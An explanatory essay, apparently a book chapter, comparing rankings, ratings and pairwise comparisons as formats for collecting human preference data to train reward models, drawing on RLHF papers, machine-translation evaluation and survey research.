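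Similar responses are hard to rank even when they are short. In one example, three translations differ only in a single word. One mistranslates it, another omits it, and the third leaves it in the foreign language. Annotators could not agree on an order for such cases. Allowing ties is the obvious remedy, but a three-way tie doesn't help a developer decide which error to fix. Ties can also make the data look better than it is, because annotators who all give up on a difficult set and mark it as a tie count as agreeing perfectly.

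Denkowski and Lavie also argue that extra annotators help ratings more than rankings. If one person rates a translation 2 and another rates it 4, the average of 3 is a usable estimate. If one ranks translation A above B and the other ranks B above A, no program can match both judgments. This was a problem for their own program, which they tuned to match as many ranked pairs as possible. It is less serious for a reward model, because opposite judgments under the Bradley–Terry loss act like a tie and pull the two rewards together.

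METEOR-NEXT, a program, scored translations by matching words and phrases with a reference translation. Its developers tuned versions of it on rankings, on 7-point adequacy ratings and on how much a person had to edit each translation to correct it. The version tuned on 2009 rankings put 63.5% of the ranked pairs from 2008 in the same order as the human judges, and the version tuned on 2009 ratings did so for 63.7%. The settings tuned on editing changed least from year to year. The three kinds of judgment came from different evaluations, so this wasn't a controlled test, but it gives no sign that a metric has to be tuned on rankings to predict them.

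### The middle of the order

The middle places in a ranking are less reliable than the ends, even if the annotator pays equal attention to every response. Under Plackett–Luce, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for responses A, B, D and E, A comes first 64% of the time and E comes last 70% of the time. B comes second only 46% of the time, and D third 48%, because each can move up or down. Each comparison between neighbors is correct 73% of the time, so the uneven reliability matters more for analyses that use the places themselves than for methods that split the ranking into pairs. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in people. Real annotators may do worse in the middle if they choose the best and worst responses first and then rush through the rest.

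In *best–worst scaling*, the annotator picks only the best and the worst of several responses, often four or five, and doesn't have to rank the ones in between. Picking A as the best of five wine-stain responses and E as the worst settles seven of the ten pairs, since A beats the other four and B, C and D each beat E. With K responses, the two choices settle 2K−3 pairs.

Training on these pairs as if they were ordinary comparisons would exaggerate some gaps. With the four rewards above, B beats D in 73.1% of complete rankings, but in 76.3% of the comparisons that best–worst choices preserve. Best–worst choices don't record which of the two ranked higher when both land in the middle, and D beats B more often than usual in those cases. Developers can avoid this bias by adding up the probabilities of all the orders that fit the annotator's two choices, as they can with ties.

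### Position and company

A response's position on the screen can affect its rank. In written surveys, people tend to choose options near the top of a list, probably because they consider those more fully and settle for the first acceptable one. Annotators who rank long responses may do the same. Shuffling the responses doesn't correct an individual ranking, but it stops the error from always favoring the same model.

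A response's rank also depends on which other responses the annotator sees. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and 40% prefer B to A. A developer then adds a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which everyone ranks directly below B. A now comes first for 60% of people and third for 40%, so its average rank is 1.8. B comes second for 60% and first for 40%, so its average rank is 1.6. Adding the copy has moved B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

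This can affect reward models too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that if a Bradley–Terry model can give each response any reward, it ranks the responses by their *Borda scores*. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. One remedy for near-copies gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but developers then have to decide what counts as similar.

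### Ratings against rankings in surveys

Survey researchers have compared the two formats for decades. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, which randomly assigned Americans to one of three versions of a question about 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Two versions used a longer form of best–worst scaling. People picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. Their answers order 55 of the 78 possible pairs of qualities but leave the seven in the middle unordered. In the third version, people rated every quality from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

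The researchers coded the rankings from 1 to 5, like the ratings, with 5 for the quality a person valued most. A 5 for honesty could therefore mean either that a parent ranked it above the other 12 qualities or that the parent rated it extremely important, perhaps along with ten others.

Alwin and Krosnick analysed this survey in *The measurement of values in surveys* and concluded that ratings and rankings gave a similar order of values for the whole sample but different relationships between the answers. Some of this difference comes from the formats themselves. In a ranking, moving one quality up pushes another down, while in ratings, people who score everything highly make all the qualities seem to rise and fall together. A developer who only wants to know which of several models people prefer on average may therefore get a similar answer from either format. The choice matters more for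 a reward model, which has to learn from individual judgments.

Researchers disagree about which format is more accurate. Many studies found rankings more reliable, but *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) reported evidence that ratings were more valid. Part of the conflict may come from people who gave nearly everything the same rating. When researchers removed these people, ratings became as valid as rankings. Ranking may help mainly by making careless people draw distinctions, although it can't make those distinctions meaningful. These studies asked about values such as honesty, which are short and familiar, so the results may not carry over to long responses that the annotator has never seen.

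### Is the best answer any good?

More careful work or a better form can reduce all of these problems, but a ranking still can't show how good each answer is in absolute terms or how large the gaps between answers are.

Developers need to know whether the top-ranked response is safe before they decide whether to discard it or release a model. The policy's training depends less on this because, as Whitfill and Slocum prove, adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change which model is best. But if annotators saw only dangerous responses, the data contains no safe answer for the policy to learn from.

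A simple remedy is to ask annotators for ratings as well, or to have them mark the point in the ranking below which responses are unacceptable. Fageot and colleagues combine ratings and comparisons in one model. They treat each rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral one, whose score the model also learns. They find that, for a fixed budget, collecting both kinds of data can give better results than collecting only one when the order of the best items matters most and the comparisons concentrate on those items. For language models, this suggests using quick ratings to find the good responses and then comparing those with each other.

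### A slight majority and a strong minority

The missing distances matter more for training. Suppose a model can give its stain-removal steps in a table or in plain sentences. Seven in ten people find the table slightly easier to follow, a benefit of 1 unit. The other three in ten use screen readers that can't read the table properly, so for them it is 10 units worse. If people choose according to Bradley–Terry, the results are:

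| Group | Value of the table over plain sentences | Chance of choosing the table |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of people | +1 | 73.1% |
| 30% of people | −10 | Almost 0% |
| Everyone | −2.3 on average | 51.2% |

The table wins, although it makes people worse off on average. Raising the minority's loss from 10 units to 100 would hardly change the result, because these people already choose plain sentences almost every time. If everyone always chose the response they liked better, the table would win 70% of the time. The example follows one in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025). To explain the cause, the paper proves in a simplified setting that Bradley–Terry training gives less weight to people whose choices are more certain, so the people who care most have the least influence. The weight is about 0.20 for someone who picks their favorite 73% of the time and about 0.01 for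 someone who picks it 99% of the time.

Longer rankings can recover some of this information. Suppose annotators rank five responses. 70% of them put the table first and plain sentences second, while the other 30% put plain sentences first and the table last. Plain sentences then win, with an average place of 1.7 against 2.2 for the table. The other three responses roughly indicate how strongly each group prefers one format over the other. Separate pairwise comparisons can do the same if annotators also compare both formats with those three. But the result depends on which responses are in the set, and a ranking of only two responses can't show how strong a preference is.

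### Can order alone identify the best model?

Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on comparisons alone can't always produce the model a developer prefers. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a spelling prompt. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about spelling. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that trains only on comparisons gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less.

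Training involves trade-offs between prompts. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts finished higher than it started. This shows that ordinal data gave the method no way to protect those prompts, but not that they were the important ones.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy was to ask five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took the annotators about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. To make the amounts comparable across annotators, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. One of the higher values was 6.34, for replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures, and one of the lower was 0.13, for a slightly more formal description of the nuclear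 family.

In a small test with two models that differed on only three prompts, training with the amounts annotators said they would pay selected the model they preferred overall 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training with choices alone. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model, adding the amounts barely changed how often it favored the preferred response (51.6%, up from 51.1%). The gap widened when they weighted the test examples by annotators' amounts (56.7% against 52.8%), but the model trained on amounts did worse on purely stylistic differences. The weighted test favors this method because it uses the same kind of amounts the model was trained on. The annotators also never had to pay, and people often overstate what they would spend.

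*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much utility can be lost in the worst case when comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. It puts every person's utility between 0 and 1 and uses a setting, β, for how reliably people choose what they prefer. At a β of 5, a person facing the largest possible gap in utility picks their favorite 99.3% of the time. At this setting, if each person makes only one comparison, every training method has some case in which the best policy gives people at least 2.5 times as much utility on average as the policy the method finds. Standard RLHF can do much worse, especially with its usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. These results describe constructed worst cases and don't estimate how much utility is lost with real chatbots.

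### Replies to the argument for amounts

Some researchers reply that order is enough under reasonable conditions. Aouad and colleagues prove that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response most people choose is also better on average. Their method counts how many comparisons the reward model gets wrong and ignores how confident it was. On simulated people modelled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would still choose the table in the screen-reader example, because people's utilities there aren't spread symmetrically.

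*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the reward model's single score and looks for a policy whose responses do as well as possible against those of any rival policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst case is about as good as any method can achieve with one comparison per person. It limits the damage from not knowing how much people prefer one answer to another, but it doesn't recover that information. It would also choose the table, which wins 51.2% of the time.

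If a population splits evenly between two responses, one comparison per person can't show whether people are indifferent or divided into two opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart under certain assumptions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably measure how much people's preferences vary unless the data shows which annotator made each choice. Developers should therefore keep that record, which takes almost no effort.

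Repeating the same comparison can also reveal how strong a preference is, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). The stronger the preference, the more consistently a person should pick the same response. This works poorly for the strongest preferences, because someone with a gap of 10 units, like the screen-reader users, would pick the other response only once in 22,000 repeats. People may also remember what they chose before, which would make a weak preference look strong.

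Showing three responses instead of two can also reveal whether people who like one response tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't reveal this, and argues for asking people to choose the best of three. Response times may indicate how strong a preference is, since people may decide faster when their preference is clear. But Kaufmann, Keim and Metz (2025), in *ResponseRank*, warn that such signals are noisy and can reflect other things, such as the time it takes to read a long response. In graded comparisons, people state the strength of their preference directly, and Afsharrad and colleagues could predict the recorded strength to within one level about 85% of the time.

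Even if developers knew exactly how much each person valued each response, they would still have to decide how to weigh one person against another. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 units to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly served would choose the first. Dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation is also a decision about how to weigh people, because it assumes that no one cares more overall than anyone else.

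### Problems that pairs share

Pairwise comparison has no middle ranks and gives annotators less to remember. Screen position and near-identical answers still affect their choices, though, and a single comparison records even less than a ranking does about how good the answers are and how strongly the annotator prefers one over another.

Forcing a choice between two equal responses also hides the fact that they are equal. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting disagreement from hidden ties. Researchers can measure the disagreement by asking the same people again, and the ties by letting them abstain. But in survey research, offering a "no opinion" option hasn't made answers more reliable, and some people seem to use it to avoid thinking.

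*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often don't express a real preference, particularly on complex questions about values. It proposes weighting a person's answers by how consistent they are. A single ranking can't provide this check, because it is always internally consistent, even when the annotator has no opinion.

Some errors arise when a reward model is fitted to the annotators' choices. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can give the lower reward to a response that every annotator prefers. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may contradict a unanimous judgment. The proof assumes that the model has every annotator's choice on every pair, so collecting complete rankings would not prevent this error.

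## Why did pairwise comparison become the usual format?

Pairwise comparison predates InstructGPT's long rankings, although those rankings are older than most of today's pairwise datasets. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed annotators two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behavior. They trained a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour.

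Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models but asked people to pick the best of four responses. OpenAI then went back to pairs for summaries and switched to rankings for InstructGPT. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used pairs for Anthropic's assistant, and Meta did the same for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023).

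| Year | Project | What annotators entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari games | The better of two clips, a tie, or "can't compare" |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | The best of four responses |
| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | The better of two, with a nine-point scale for confidence |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | The better of two, with an eight-point scale for strength |
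| 2023 | Llama 2 | The better of two, with one of four strengths |

Paul Christiano co-wrote the first three papers, and Dario Amodei co-wrote those three and Anthropic's, so these changes weren't a dispute between rival schools. The developers gave several reasons for their choices, but some of those reasons only support comparing responses over scoring them and don't explain why annotators should compare two instead of five.

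### Do people compare more consistently than they score?

Vilar, Leusch and colleagues argued for pairwise comparison in *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Through Binary System Comparisons* (2007), presented at the same workshop where WMT's organisers reported their first trial of rankings. Seven bilingual annotators judged five systems that had translated European Parliament speeches from English into Spanish. For each pair of systems, every annotator read 100 sentences and chose the better translation or called a tie. The researchers preferred choices to ratings because a score such as 3 is hard to define precisely. They gave no guidelines on how to choose, both to keep the decision simple and to keep artificial rules from interfering with judgments of how useful a translation was.

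When two annotators compared the same pair of translations, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. In 30% of cases, one called a tie and the other didn't, and in only 10% did they pick opposite winners. The 1-to-5 ratings for adequacy and fluency matched exactly only about a third of the time, and nearly a third differed by two points or more.

Annotators choosing among three answers will agree by chance more often than annotators choosing among five. Ties made up 27% of the pairwise judgments, so random choices with that share of ties would match about 34% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.39. For exact matches on the five-point scale, kappa would be about 0.17 if all five ratings were equally common, and lower if the ratings bunched together. Pairwise comparison keeps its advantage after this correction. But a strict annotator and a generous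 one can give different ratings and still agree on the order, and Vilar and colleagues acknowledged that such habits may have affected their figures. When the WMT organisers reduced ratings to an order, the advantage of pairwise comparison was much smaller.

The two methods also ranked the systems differently. In direct comparisons, systems A and C were practically level, at 250 wins to 247. In the ratings, C was clearly ahead, averaging 3.53 for adequacy against A's 2.93. The ratings covered different sentences, so it is hard to tell which result was more accurate. Greater agreement between annotators doesn't settle that question, because annotators can agree on a poor criterion.

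Vilar and colleagues saved effort by sorting the systems with seven comparisons instead of all ten. Sorting assumes that the results contain no cycles, but Lopez later found cycles in most of the WMT contests he examined. WMT's organisers accepted the case against ratings but replaced them with rankings of five translations, which also don't require anyone to define what a score of 3 means.

Ziegler and colleagues, who worked on language models, reported in a footnote that people in early trials struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for robot movements. Neither paper gives figures for this. Ziegler and colleagues' remark is also about fine distinctions on a longer scale, so it is weak evidence against five levels with a written definition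 for each.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also cites other research in a footnote to defend its choice of comparisons over ratings. The project still used 1-to-7 ratings to evaluate the finished summaries for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. OpenAI therefore considered ratings reliable enough to measure a model's average quality, but preferred comparisons for training a reward model.

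Using pairs doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the summary project, annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs (a kappa of 0.54). At Anthropic, annotators and researchers agreed on about 63% (a kappa of 0.26), though this figure comes from about 320 comparisons that Bai and colleagues suspected were unusually hard. OpenAI also trained its annotators closely and gave them regular feedback, while Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Since both projects showed two responses at a time, this difference in guidance may explain part of the gap.

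### What if the scores were perfect?

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores. They replaced the human annotators with a program that had access to the true reward in each game or robot task. In one version, the program identified which of two clips had earned more reward. In the other, it gave each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimizing the squared error.

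| Tasks | Simulated judgments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 700 | Comparisons worked much better |
| Atari games | 5,500 | Large differences, but neither method was consistently better |

Exact scores did worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, even though they contain all the information in a comparison and more. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the rewards varied greatly in size. With squared error, a 10% mistake on a clip worth 1,000 points adds 2,500 times as much to the loss as a 10% mistake on a clip worth 20, so clips with large scores dominate training. For the Atari games, the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the model only had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative.

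A scale from 1 to 5 can't produce such extreme differences, so we can learn little about five-point ratings from the robot result. The Atari games are a closer parallel, and neither method did better overall on them. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar result on artificial tasks, where comparisons were "almost as useful" as scores. These tests suggest that developers lose little by collecting comparisons, which is a good reason to use them if people find scoring harder. But the tests can't show whether people do, because the ratings came from a program that never makes mistakes.

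### More prompts or more responses?

Meta used pairs for a different reason. Its annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different versions of the model. According to *Llama 2*, Meta preferred this format to others "mainly because it enables us to maximize the diversity of collected prompts". Meta left other formats for future work, so it did not measure how much the extra diversity helped.

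Meta was clearly right that pairwise comparison covers more prompts for a fixed number of pairs. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons, and rankings of five would have produced as many from only about 142,000 sets of responses. But developers pay for annotators' time, and ranking five responses, which yields ten pairs, takes much less time than making ten separate comparisons.

A fairer comparison holds the amount of reading constant. In Meta's data, the average prompt has 31 tokens and the average response 234. In OpenAI's summary data, the average Reddit post has 336 tokens and the average summary 35. The table uses these lengths to compare one ranking of five responses with two or three separate pairs.

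| Task | Tokens read, Meta's chats | Tokens read, OpenAI's summaries | Prompts covered | Pairs gained | Most information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank five responses | 1,202 | 512 | 1 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Compare two responses to each of two prompts | 999 | 812 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compare two responses to each of three prompts | 1,499 | 1,219 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For chats, ranking five responses takes about as much reading as comparing 2.4 separate pairs. The ranking yields more pairs and, even after allowing for their overlap, more information, but all of it concerns a single prompt. A reward model has to score recipes, computer code and letters of condolence, so one comparison of each may improve it more than the exact order of five recipes.

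Ranking five summaries takes less reading than making two separate comparisons, because the annotator reads the long post only once. OpenAI used pairs for its summaries anyway, so reading effort can't have been its only concern.

Annotators also spend time deciding, and sorting five responses can take seven mental comparisons. If deciding takes much longer than reading, the annotator could use the same effort to make seven separate comparisons, which would cover seven prompts and give up to seven bits of information, slightly more than the ranking. Pairs are therefore more attractive when prompts are short and responses are hard to tell apart, and rankings when prompts are long and the decisions are easy.

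Meta's annotators also had to write a new prompt before each comparison, which took the same time whether two or five responses followed. Counting that time makes rankings look better relative to pairwise comparisons, unless the new prompts are valuable in themselves. Christiano and colleagues noticed a similar effect with video. Annotators needed a while to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers used clips just long enough to make that effort worthwhile.

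### Choosing a reply so that the chat can continue

Anthropic's annotators held live conversations with the model. At each turn they saw two replies, chose one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. If annotators had only rated the replies, they might have given both a 4, and the ratings wouldn't have determined which one to continue from.

Bai and colleagues don't present this design as an argument for pairs, and it is only a partial one. A conversation needs one reply to continue from, which an annotator could also pick from four replies or from the top of a ranking. But more replies would slow the conversation. The average reply in Anthropic's helpfulness data has 88 tokens, so over four turns an annotator reads about 700 tokens with two replies per turn and nearly 1,800 with five. Developers can avoid this delay by collecting rankings after the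 conversation ends, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

To find out how the model could go wrong, Anthropic asked some annotators to provoke it and choose the *more harmful* reply each time. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, so these conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to continue from the better reply. A ranking would have had the same problem if it had been used in the same way, both to judge the replies and to choose which one continued the conversation.

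### Scales inside the pair

Developers who gave up scoring single responses soon added scales to their comparisons. Anthropic's scale, as Lambert describes it, runs from 1 to 8, with four levels of preference for each response. A 5 on this scale means a slight preference for response B, but in a five-point graded comparison it means the strongest possible preference for B.

The nine-point scale in the summary project measured how confident annotators were that one summary was better, rather than how much better it was. An annotator can be certain that correcting a spelling mistake improves the wine-stain answer but think the improvement is small. Llama 2's annotators could call their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", so the lowest grade covers both a tiny difference and uncertainty about which answer is better.

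Meta also used two seven-point scales for evaluation. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, where 7 was best, to check the reward models. They compared finished models by grading pairs of responses on seven levels from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

For training, Meta turned the grade of preference that annotators had stated into a margin in the Bradley–Terry loss. UltraFeedback later took its margins from differences between ratings instead. Meta tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones, and tested how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which response was more helpful.

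| Annotator's grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

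Suppose the preferred response's reward is already 1 higher than the other's. Without a margin, training pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 0.27. With a margin of 3, the strength is 0.88, and it doesn't fall to 0.27 until the gap reaches 4. The margin helped most on pairs with the clearest differences, but it raised overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. It also tended to split the rewards into a high group and a low group, especially when it was large. Meta saw this as a reason for further work, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the rewards.

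Using the margins also assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. In the large set, the margin grows by the same amount from "slightly better" to "better" as from "better" to "significantly better", although nobody asked the annotators whether they considered those steps equal. Treating five-point ratings as amounts is risky for the same reason.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested the margin again at NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators chose which response was better and graded the preference at one of three strengths, or rejected both responses as invalid. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test comparisons, reward models trained with and without the margin both scored 91.5%. A third version scored 92.7%. It multiplied the loss by the grade, so a "much better" pair counted three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, but it didn't require a particular gap between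 the two responses' rewards. All three versions improved when they started from a model already trained on ratings, scoring 93.7% with the multiplied loss, 93.0% with the margin and 92.7% with the plain loss. The strength of a preference seems to contain useful information, but the gains on this one benchmark are small.

### From grades back to a yes or no

Many developers record the strength of a preference and then ignore most or all of it. In the summary project, OpenAI trained its reward model only on which summary the annotator preferred. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest grade and gave the rest equal weight. Anthropic had told annotators to use that grade when two replies were equally good or bad, so this mostly removed ties, though it presumably removed some real but slight preferences too.

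OpenAI researchers found that low-confidence comparisons were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding annotators who agreed less with the others didn't help either. This suggests that weak judgments can be worth keeping, but the confidence result concerns judgments of summaries, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to drop slight preferences between chat replies.

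Averaging can also create ties that no annotator entered. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA offered no tie option so that annotators would look for small differences instead of choosing a neutral answer. If two annotators slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second, their grades were −1, −1 and 1. The average rounds to zero, so the researchers excluded the pair, although a majority vote would have favored the first response. Pairs that averaged zero made up 22% of the samples.

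*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same six grades for a larger dataset of 40,476 comparisons, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues published the pairs that averaged zero but didn't train their reward models on them. Annotators hired through one company mostly gave clear preferences, while those hired through another, who judged the multilingual responses, more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first company had trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If training explains the difference, "better" can mean different things to different groups of annotators, just as a 4 can on a rating scale.

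HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which suggests excellent agreement, but the researchers calculated it after removing outlying judgments and the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Weighted kappa measures agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In Wang and colleagues' earlier dataset, similar cleaning, along with removing pairs whose scores averaged zero, raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. The 0.49 better reflects how much people agree when they first grade a pair.

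### Practice in 2026

Lambert describes graded comparison as the most common way to collect human preferences. Developers usually train on which response won, and often keep any ratings as extra information. He also says that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its complete human preference data along with its collection methods. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent release of human preference data for models, and the leading companies may use different formats privately.

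A shared format also makes it easier to combine data from different sources. Meta combined its own comparisons with about 1.5 million from public datasets by storing each as a chosen response and a rejected one, though the public data ranged from summaries to programming questions. Developers can also create such pairs without annotators, for instance by pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with a wrong one. Once most data and training software use this format, a developer who prefers rankings has to convert them or write new code, which probably helps keep pairs popular.

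Products collect preferences in several formats. ChatGPT has shown users two responses side by side, and Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets users choose a winner or a tie. Other chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which amount to a two-point rating of a single response. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users several images for each request and trains on the one they select. This is the best-of-K choice that Ziegler and colleagues used for text. It suits images because people can look over four pictures much faster than they can read four long answers.

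## Do experiments show that comparing works better than scoring?

Many developers collect comparisons partly because they believe people compare more reliably than they score. Researchers have tested this belief, with mixed results. The format can affect the annotators' consistency, the reward model's accuracy and the final language model's quality, and a format that does well on one of these can do badly on another. In the experiments below, each score applies to a single item, and higher scores are better for responses and translations.

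### Are people more consistent when they compare?

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment to one of two versions of the same task. In one version, people entered a number for every item. In the other, they picked the item with the higher value from each pair. To compare the two versions, the researchers turned the numbers into choices and counted each tie as half an error.

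| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
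| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are the share of judgments on which people disagreed.

In all seven tasks, people who compared items made fewer errors and finished sooner than people who scored them, so people evidently don't compare by first scoring each item in their heads. Someone may not know how many miles separate Boston and Denver but still know that Denver is farther from Boston than New York is.

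The advantage was largest for distances, which few people can estimate in miles. It was only two percentage points for taglines and five for search results, and judging those is closer to judging a chatbot's response. The times also make comparison look slightly better than it is, because one choice covers two items. People who compared probably entered about half as many answers, yet on the taglines they still took almost three-quarters as long as people who scored.

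A choice contains less information than a number, so fewer errors don't guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues checked this on three tasks by repeatedly drawing five people from each group and estimating the true values from their answers. Comparisons gave more accurate values for distances (an average squared error of 0.168, against 0.330 for scores) and for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, scores were slightly more accurate (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks.

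The researchers also proved that, in a simple model of how people judge, collecting more judgments reduces the error at the same rate for comparing and scoring. The better format is therefore the one with sufficiently low noise, regardless of the project's size. They advise trying both on a few items with known answers before choosing. That works for questions of fact, but not for judging the quality of poems, which have no known correct scores.

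### One-to-five ratings of translations

After eBay's star ratings failed, Kreutzer and colleagues ran a controlled study of the two formats on text. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations from different systems. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students compared the two translations of each sentence and could answer "no preference". Some items appeared twice to check whether each annotator answered consistently. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and accounts for the size of each disagreement.

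| Agreement (alpha) | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Between annotators, ratings standardized | 0.282 | Not possible |
| With oneself on a repeat, on average | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Between the most consistent annotators | 0.506 (8 of 16 people) | 0.391 (5 of 14 people) |
| Between annotators, without the most disputed items | 0.324 | 0.352 |

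In the first row, annotators agreed no better when they compared than when they scored, contrary to the usual view. Standardizing each person's ratings raised agreement further, since some students were stricter than others. Comparisons can't be corrected this way. If one annotator cares most about grammar and another about vocabulary, their choices will differ, and adjusting for strictness won't make them agree.

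The remaining rows are less clear. Annotators matched their own earlier judgments more often when they compared, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). After the researchers removed inconsistent people, ratings scored 0.506 and comparisons 0.391. These figures are hard to compare because the cutoff for self-agreement was 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for comparisons. When the researchers removed disputed translations instead, comparisons scored slightly higher. The standardized ratings' lead over comparisons, 0.282 to 0.239, was not statistically significant either. Every value in the table is well below the 0.67 that Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions.

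The students found comparing a little easier than rating, giving comparing 5.7 and rating 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those who rated had trouble weighing different kinds of error, especially in long sentences with one serious mistake, while those who compared had trouble when both translations were similar or similarly bad. Kreutzer and colleagues had deliberately picked pairs that differed in quality, so comparing may be harder when both responses come from the same model.

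In NVIDIA's data, by contrast, annotators agreed slightly more when comparing responses than when scoring them. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses and then make a graded comparison. After the researchers removed outlying judgments, weighted kappa was 0.84 for the comparisons and 0.79 for the one-to-five helpfulness ratings. But the annotators had already rated both responses before they compared them, which probably made their choices more careful.

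### Ratings and choices often contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons pick the same winners, as they should if they measure the same thing. The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca, a small chat model. Thirteen annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the responses in pairs, with ties allowed. (The paper calls these choices "rankings", but nobody ranked more than two responses at a time.) The researchers combined several people's judgments of each item, converted the ratings into choices, and checked how often the two formats agreed. They ran the same check on 42,000 pairs that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had judged in both formats.

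| Result of the two formats | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A winner in one, a tie in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

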